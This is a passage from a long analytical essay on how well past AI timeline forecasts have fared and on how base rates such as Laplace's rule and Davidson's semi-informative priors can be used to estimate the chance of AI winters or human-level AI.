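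Muehlhauser read many of these predictions in their original sources and found that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. In 1960, for example, Simon forecast that machines would be technically capable of any work, but he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he had human-level AI in mind. This context makes Simon's economic forecast less extreme, but it helps his technical forecast less. That forecast was wrong on any reading, because no machine in 1980 could do most human jobs.

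The most extreme quotation may be invented. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky had told him to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

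Minsky later said that he had shared John McCarthy's view at the time that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't confirm this, since the earliest record he found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. But Minsky's documented forecasts were optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

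Some of their contemporaries were more careful. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He added that people and computers might work as partners for 10 years or 500 before machines took over. Most early AI papers gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The famous quotations therefore probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

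### The 1972 survey

The earliest known survey, from 1972, supports this. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence.

| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

Linear interpolation between these figures puts the median at about 42 years, or 2014. The typical respondent was too optimistic, but by much less than Simon or Good. The 42% who chose more than 50 years can still turn out to be right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who chose "20 to 50 years" thought a longer wait very unlikely.

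Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but it also described how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried in the article that a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment.

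On Muehlhauser's reading, experts promised human-level AI on a large scale only once before the present boom, though people often say they did so in every boom. In the 1980s, he finds, they mainly promised profitable software. The crash after 1987 is therefore good evidence about investors' expectations but little evidence about how well experts forecast human-level AI.

### Always twenty years away

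Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 257 AI predictions they started with, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern of waiting times.

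They also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had based this on a misread spreadsheet. The column they used to identify experts recorded how a forecaster had reached a prediction, so someone who relied on intuition could count as an expert and someone who used a model could count as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the "expert" group. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the mistake.

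Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' backgrounds.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic group. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

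The sample is also small and far from random. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection into four categories: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from interviews that one blogger did in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, and the last number should probably be 19, because he also says the first three categories make up about 70% of the total, and 46 of 65 is 71%. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, and other searchers might have found quite different forecasts.

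Even a perfect sample of past forecasts couldn't show that today's are too early. Suppose forecasters have said "in twenty years" every year since 1955, and human-level AI arrives in 2035. Forecasts made before 2015 would be too early, the 2015 forecast would be right, and later ones would be too late. Predicting the same wait every year suggests that forecasters aren't learning much from events, which is a reason to give their dates less weight, whether those dates are early or late.

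### Forecasts from computing power

Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in computing power to find when machines would match it.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed for roughly $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. (These figures count simple arithmetic, which flatters graphics chips.)

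Human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold by the late 1990s, and in *Robot* (1999) he expected general-purpose robots with about a lizard's intelligence by 2010 and human-level ones by 2040. The 2010 forecast was too early, and it is too soon to judge the one for 2040.

Armstrong and Sotala explain why such forecasts can get the hardware right and the AI wrong. They distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Grind is fairly predictable, and their best example is the growth of computing power. A forecaster who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that only grind remains, and they found that many such forecasters never argued for that assumption.

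A more elaborate forecast of this kind underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person and when someone would be willing to pay for it. The median date was 2052, and two years later Cotra moved it to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander checked the assumptions in a retrospective, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Alexander found that Cotra had been about right on spending and the price of computing. But the forecast assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander put the true figure at 200%. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at the first rate and 59,000-fold at the second.

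Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. Like Moravec's dates, Cotra's depended heavily on an input nobody could measure well.

### Researchers' dated milestones

Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. In 2016 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In 2022 the group put the same questions to about 740 researchers, mostly different people. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023.

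| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a mobile game | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |

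The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than their median forecast and six came later. Those surveyed in 2022 did badly, since nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of the milestones had already been reached before the survey, and respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But this doesn't explain the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey.

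Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Respondents may judge by how far away a task sounds, such as a few years for something hard but not impossible, and give much the same answer whenever someone asks. The two surveys were six years apart, and the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same waiting time. Answering this way gave reasonable forecasts in 2016, but by 2022 the same waiting times were far too long.

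The researchers' dates for human-level AI also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 they gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, which means nearly the same thing, they gave 2138, 77 years later. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median for the question about tasks was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

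### Surprises on tests, and errors elsewhere

In mid-2021, the forecasting company Hypermind ran a contest to predict how AI would score on two difficult tests a year later. The results surprised superforecasters too, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
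| MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | 7% | 13% | 50% |

On MATH, the forecasters thought a score of even 20% was extremely unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who organised the contest, had expected slower progress than they did. His forecasts were much more accurate the next year, when the true scores on both tests fell near the middle of his predicted range.

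Forecasters also underestimated spending. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Sam Altman later said it cost more than $100 million.

A larger set of questions shows a more mixed pattern than these surprises do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction.

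The computing result deserves less weight, because some of its questions were about a list of supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations. The paper counts may reflect conference deadlines more than progress. Still, the tournament shows that whether forecasters seem too cautious or too excited can depend on the choice of questions, since they underestimated the test scores and overestimated the number of papers.

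A later survey had similar results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
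| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were fairly accurate about AI's test results, although they expected rapid progress. Their biggest errors were underestimating the money involved and overestimating public concern. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate short-term forecasts doesn't show whose long-term date is better.

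More cautious groups' forecasts were still too slow in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that year, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, the median expert's date for eight-hour software tasks was 2030. The 80% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, was about three hours in spring 2026. It would reach eight hours within six months if it doubled every four months, or within ten months if it doubled every seven. Progress would have to slow sharply for the 2030 date to be right.

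### Forecasts that were too fast

People who expect rapid progress have also made errors. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year, but neither happened.

*AI 2027* is more useful to grade because it made many detailed predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared each measure's actual growth with the growth in its own scenario. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, so 13 months of progress in the scenario took about 20 months in reality.

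- On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than AI companies reached that value in the scenario.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model had implied. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace in a graph the authors had published, which contained an error.

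By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That isn't directly comparable with their earlier figure of 65%, because it leaves out some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. Their biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had. They were grading their own forecasts and chose how to combine the measures. The 65% comes from averaging by category, and averaging the individual predictions from 2025 gives 75%.

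Progress at 65–90% of the predicted pace means *AI 2027* was too fast, though still much closer than most forecasts that assumed slow progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, sometimes predicted events too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. But he also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment isn't independent.

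Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. Aschenbrenner also underestimated spending. He projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, while Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, put the likely total at $650–700 billion.

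Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, dismissed concerns about advanced AI in 2015 but now gives much more weight to the people who took it seriously then. That is sensible up to a point, but some of the people he met became famous because their bet on AI succeeded. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, 1990s futurists whose predictions he considers an example of speculation "going badly wrong". The same circle produced many of the forecasts that Muehlhauser studied.

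Forecasts can also overreact to news. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI will be able to do several things, including pass a college entrance exam, play a video game and hold a convincing conversation. Alexander found that the community's date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose by about 15 years over the next year, and fell back to around 2033 in spring 2022. The second fall followed a Google paper showing that larger models kept improving, which many forecasters already expected. In July 2026 the date was August 2028.

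### Whether the two records conflict

Early forecasts of human-level AI looked decades ahead and were too optimistic, whereas most recent underestimates concern test scores a few years ahead at most. Both records can be accurate, because people may overestimate long-term progress toward human-level AI and still underestimate short-term progress on tests.

The record on human-level AI is also one-sided. Until such AI exists, events can prove a forecast too early but never too late. The table shows how four long-range forecasts would look if it arrived in 2030 or in 2060. (The definitions differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.)

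| Forecast | Date given | If it arrives in 2030 | If it arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 52 years too early | 82 years too early |
| Median of the 1972 survey | About 2014 | 16 years too early | 46 years too early |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 2061 | 31 years too late | 1 year too late |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 22 years too late | 8 years too early |

The founders were too optimistic in either case. But nobody can yet say whether experts in general have been too optimistic since 2016, and correcting today's forecasts for the founders' error assumes that today's experts make the same one.

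Other fields provide little evidence on how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports on a search for such evidence, which found that many old forecasts were too vague to grade and that few came with probabilities or a simple method to compare them with. For example, whether a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true depends on whether a chess computer counts. The best studies mostly covered forecasts of up to five years.

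The record of short-term forecasts doesn't transfer easily to forecasts of human-level AI either. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expected AI to score 50% on MATH in 2025 and human-level AI to follow ten years later, in 2035. AI reached that score in 2022. If human-level AI still followed ten years later, it would arrive in 2032. But if the score was a smaller step than the forecaster thought, and human-level AI was still 15 years away, it would arrive in 2037. The forecaster would then have predicted human-level AI two years too early, despite predicting the MATH score three years too late.

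According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Simon's predicted date for a computer chess champion was 30 years too early, and the computer that won could do almost nothing besides play chess.

The corrections should therefore depend on what is being forecast. For tests that developers are trying to pass, recent experience supports earlier dates than most experts give. It also supports more caution in predicting how quickly the public will react. For human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala recommend much greater uncertainty, which makes both early and late dates more plausible. Alexander warns that people tend to apply such uncertainty in only one direction, with sceptics concluding that AI will come later and people impressed by recent progress concluding that it will come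 sooner.

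## How much weight a few past episodes can bear

Forecasters who use AI's past have to turn it into a probability. They can get very different probabilities from the same few episodes, depending on what they count and what they compare AI with.

### The reference class problem

The present boom belongs to several classes of events. It is an AI boom, an investment boom and an attempt at an ambitious research goal. It may also be producing a general-purpose technology, one that changes work across the economy as electricity did.

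| Reference class | Record | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms | On the usual count, two booms and two winters | Will funding for AI collapse? |
| Technology investment booms | About three in four of some 200 ended in a bust | Will AI shares crash? |
| Ambitious research goals | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | When will researchers reach human-level AI? |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | When will researchers reach human-level AI? |

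The second row is Warren and Gildea's count. The last two come from Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The 75-year median is based only on goals that researchers reached, and nobody knows how much to adjust it for goals that are still out of reach. Taken at face value, it would put human-level AI in 2031, 75 years after the field began.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that all the main accounts of probability have a version of this problem, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief, although it is usually seen as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens. So a forecaster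 can't avoid the problem by calling a number a personal judgement, because they still have to decide which features of the case to base it on.

An insurer with a million customers can partly solve the reference class problem by testing which groupings of customers best predict claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. The first arrival of human-level AI is a single case, so no statistical test can pick the right class for it.

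### The argument over the "outside view"

People use "the outside view" to mean several different things, though forecasters sometimes talk as if there were only one. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, asked people to stop using the term. He had noticed them applying it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, and feeling that a claim was too strange to be true. People had called Cotra's forecast from computing power both an outside view and an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

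His main worry was that people trust weaker methods because reference classes have a good reputation. Looking up how long similar projects took is a well-tested way to correct a planner's optimism, but no such evidence supports relying on a feeling that human-level AI sounds like science fiction.

Kokotajlo thought an outside view works best when there are many past cases. He therefore disagreed with someone who had told him that people must use the outside view to understand advanced AI taking off because nobody has ever seen it happen. He suggested the word "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or a looser resemblance, and by that standard the AI winters are an analogy.

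One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer would have preferred that Kokotajlo only ask people to say more exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger request. Another commenter thought the terms marked a real difference between looking for patterns, the outside view, and looking at mechanisms, the inside view.

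For AI timelines, it is enough to ask anyone who says that the outside view puts human-level AI decades away to list the cases behind that claim. Listing them usually shows how few there are.

### Winters per year

The simplest count treats winters as events that start at random, at a constant average rate. If there have been w winters in the 70 years since 1956, the expected number in the next ten years is 10w/70. The chance of at least one is then

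P = 1 − e^(−10w/70)

where e is about 2.718.

| Winters since 1956 | Chance of a new one within ten years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4–55% |
| 2 | 25% | 3–64% |
| 3 | 35% | 8–71% |

People usually count two AI winters, but counting only one is defensible because the 1970s winter is doubtful. A count of three would have to include a more local collapse, such as the end of US funding for machine translation.

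The choice between counting one, two or three winters matters less than it seems. Even if everyone agreed on two, and the rate were constant, the data would fit a ten-year chance of a winter anywhere from 3% to 64%.

The rate probably isn't constant either. A new winter can't begin during an old one, and spending has to be high before it can collapse, so it might be better to count only boom years. On the usual dates, the booms ran from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987, and from 2012 until now, or 39 years in total. Two winters in 39 years give a 40% chance of another in the next ten. If the 1970s had no winter, and 1956 to 1987 was one long boom, there has been one winter in 45 boom years, and the chance is 20%.

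### Winters per boom

People who expect another winter often count booms instead of years. Both earlier booms ended in a winter, so the simple fraction is two out of two, or 100%. Nobody should be certain of anything after two cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

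(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. For two busts in two booms, the rule gives a probability of 3/4, or 75%, that the next boom will end in a bust.

That matches the figure for the 200 technology booms, but it is much less certain. If every underlying bust rate was equally plausible at the start, two busts in two booms leave a 95% range from 29% to 99%. For 150 busts in 200 booms, the range is about 69% to 80%.

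The 75% also has no time limit. It includes the case where the boom lasts until 2060 and then collapses, so it is compatible with a 25% chance of a winter within ten years. Laplace's rule gives 33% for the next ten years if each year since 1956 is a trial and two of them began a winter. Most of the difference between 75% and 25% therefore comes from counting booms instead of years.

A more serious problem is that people identify past booms by how they ended. Historians call fast growth in a field a boom if it ends in a crash, but usually describe it as the growth of an industry if it slows down gently. Relational databases started out much as expert systems did, but no crash followed, so few people think of a database boom. Machine learning grew through the 1990s and 2000s, often under other names, and it doesn't appear on the usual lists of AI booms. Those lists therefore overstate how often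 fast growth ends in a crash.

The bias could be large when the list is this short.

| What the list should contain | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|
| Two booms, two winters | 75% |
| Two booms, one winter | 50% |
| Two winters, plus two periods of fast growth that ended gently | 50% |
| One winter, plus three periods of fast growth that ended gently | 33% |

To avoid the bias, a forecaster would have to define a boom by how it starts, for example as any three years in which spending on AI doubles. They could then list every such period and see what happened next, but the spending records for the 1970s are too poor for this.

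The present boom is also evidence, even though nobody knows how it will end. It has already lasted 14 years, about twice as long as the expert-systems boom. Those years are included as years without a winter when we count by boom years, but are left out when we count by boom. The boom-year figures of 20% and 40% are therefore the most reasonable of these estimates, though they are still very uncertain.

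### A starting probability for human-level AI

Predicting a winter isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, so that question needs its own base rate. One way to estimate it is to treat each past year of AI research as a failed attempt. After 70 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year and a 12% chance within the next ten years.

Davidson first tried Laplace's rule and found it far too optimistic. The rule starts at 50%, so with one-year trials it would have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

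He instead proposes what he calls a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the evidence in question. This one uses some general knowledge, such as how long ambitious research usually takes, but ignores how AI works. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

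The main input is the chance of success in the first year, written as 1/m. The simple version works like this:

1. Before the research starts, imagine m earlier attempts, one of which succeeded. The chance for the first year is 1/m.
2. After n failed years there are m + n attempts, still with one success. The chance for the next year is 1/(m + n), and the chance that it fails is (m + n − 1)/(m + n).
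3. The chance that the next k years all fail is (m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1). Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1).
4. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within k years:

P = k / (n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule sets m to 2. After 70 years of failure, it gives a 10/81 chance, or 12%, of success in the next ten years. Setting m to 300 lowers the chance to 10/379, or 2.6%. The model gives an even chance of success within the first m − 1 years, so someone who chooses 300 implies that in 1956 they would have expected the work to take about three centuries.

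Davidson used four reference classes to choose m. The third column applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten years | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, ambitious technology that an established research field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.3–8% | Most |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 6% | Weakly |
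| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4% | Least |

The second class works as a check, because if researchers are trying to build about ten such technologies and each has a high chance of success, the method predicts an implausible number of them within a decade. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AI the least. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

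The formula also shows that the weight of AI's long record of failure depends on m. Seventy failed years cut the chance for the next year from 50% to 1.4% if m is 2, but only from 0.33% to 0.27% if m is 300. The record is therefore strong evidence against someone who expected quick success, like Herbert Simon, but it should barely change the view of someone who always expected a long wait. A forecaster who gives human-level AI less than a 1% chance in the next ten years has to choose an m of about 1,000, so most of that scepticism comes from the choice of m rather than from AI's history.

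Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. One commenter on the LessWrong version called the method useless, objecting that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, whatever the value of m. To see how much this matters, Davidson also modelled AGI as a set of separate achievements that researchers must all complete. That made early success very unlikely, but with his central value it raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. The commenter's objection to the probability is stronger, because the choice of m changes the result far more than the shape of the model does.

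### Years or research effort

The calculation treats 1957 and 2026 as equal attempts, although only a handful of people worked on AI in 1957. If research produces AI, calendar years are the wrong unit for counting attempts.

Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. This comes from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. He argues that evidence from other fields suggests φ is below 1, in which case each 1% increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage. He then assumes that each such rise is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI.

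Under this approach, a field that grows faster gets through more trials each year. His main estimate was that AI research grew by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. With m still at 300, the formula combines 175 ordinary years of failure with 25 ordinary years to come and gives a probability of about 5% for the next decade, nearly twice the 2.6% from calendar years.

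When m is 2, the result hardly changes from 12%. Faster growth adds both future trials and past failures, and these roughly cancel for someone whose forecast depends mainly on the past failures. So the objection to calendar years helps people who expected AI to be hard more than people who expected it to be easy.

He also counted increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting research and 15% when counting computing power. For the last estimate, he considered two levels of spending on the largest run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. OpenAI had probably passed the $100 million level with GPT-4 in 2022, so the estimate based on computing power would now be higher, all else equal.

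He put 30% of his initial weight on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted those weights to reflect the failure to develop AGI so far. His final estimates, from 2021, were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

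A commenter under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed counting the people who take an interest in AI timing. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of them join during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AI soon. This follows only if the growth ends because AI arrives. Interest could also stop growing because people get bored or disappointed, as happened with attendance at AI conferences after 1986. Being near the end of the growth would then be no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

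### What evidence from this boom should change

Davidson deliberately left out everything AI can do, and he meant his figures as a starting point. A forecaster then has to decide how much to adjust them for the present boom.

Suppose that a boom either succeeds, by leading to human-level AI, or fails. The rule for changing a probability is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the boom succeeds ÷ chance of the evidence if it fails)

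A 50% chance that a boom will succeed is the same as odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is four times more likely in a boom that succeeds than in one that fails raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Evidence that is equally likely in both leaves the probability at 50%, however impressive it is.

AI's history is most useful for estimating the denominator of that fraction. The expert-systems boom had rapid investment, competition between governments, and products that saved companies millions. It still failed in this sense, so seeing the same things today should move a forecast very little.

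Evidence that was missing from both earlier booms can justify a larger change in the forecast. One candidate is a single kind of system that keeps getting better at many different tasks as its developers add computing power. If this happened in neither of two failed booms, Laplace's rule gives it a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, chance of happening in a third failed boom. Even if it were certain to happen in a successful boom, it would be only four times as likely there as in a failed one. Counting past failures alone therefore can't justify raising the probability that the current boom succeeds from 50% to more than 80%. A forecaster who wants to justify a larger increase has to explain why expert systems couldn't improve in this way and why the difference matters, which is an inside view.

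No boom has yet led to human-level AI, so there is no record from which to estimate the fraction's numerator. People who think today's methods will get there would put it close to 100%, while those who expect human-level AI to come from a quite different method would put it lower, since a boom could then succeed without this pattern.

The starting estimate still matters after we update it on the evidence. The simple formula gives a 2.6% chance of success within ten years. If the evidence is four times as likely with human-level AI that close as without it, the chance rises to about 10%. For the chance to reach 50%, the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely.

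Several pieces of evidence can add up to that, but only if they are independent. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index don't count as two, because they largely measure the same progress in the same models. The forecast also has to include unfavourable evidence. If the poor results on tasks that need judgement are half as likely in a boom that succeeds as in one that fails, odds of success of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

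### Mixing two forecasts

Many people don't work through the evidence like this. They take one forecast from current trends and another from history, and average them. Suppose a trend model gives a 70% chance of human-level AI within ten years and a historical one gives 10%. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Weight on history | Weight on the trend | Combined chance | How many times likelier the evidence would have to be |
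|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 55% | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 6 |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 3 |

The last column compares the average with the odds rule by giving the strength of evidence that would move someone from the historical 10% to the combined figure. A person who chooses equal weights is in effect claiming that what has happened in this boom is six times as likely if human-level AI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. That claim is easier to debate than a weight of 50%.

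Kokotajlo objects to picking such weights by intuition. He says this isn't a lesson of forecasting tournaments or the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known ones. Averaging also makes little sense when one forecast leaves out evidence that the other includes. A semi-informative prior is meant to supply the starting probability, so it isn't a rival to a trend model. Averaging is more reasonable when a forecaster has two complete models and doesn't know which is correct.

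Open Philanthropy found few studies that could show which methods made long-range forecasts more accurate, so it is hard to justify the weights by comparing how well each method has predicted events ten or more years ahead. Even Tetlock's work is of limited help. He asked experts for forecasts of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year ones had come due when he published the results in 2005. The forecasts also covered subjects such as elections and defence spending, where base rates are much easier to find than for human-level AI.

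Forecasters can also let events change the weights. In Davidson's example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a button makes a popping sound 80% or 1% of the time. Someone who presses it once and hears nothing should lower the chance of the 80% setting from 50% to about 17%. Davidson shows that a person who keeps the weights at 50% will give inconsistent answers to the same question and could lose money on bets whatever happens.

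Forecasters could do this with AI by agreeing on a nearer event that the two models predict differently, such as AI completing half of a fresh set of month-long software tasks by February 2028. If the trend model gives this an 80% chance and the historical one 30% (again invented), and both models start with equal weight, the result would change the weights as follows.

| Result in February 2028 | New weight on history | New weight on the trend | Combined chance of human-level AI |
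|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of the tasks | 27% | 73% | 54% |
| AI falls short | 78% | 22% | 23% |

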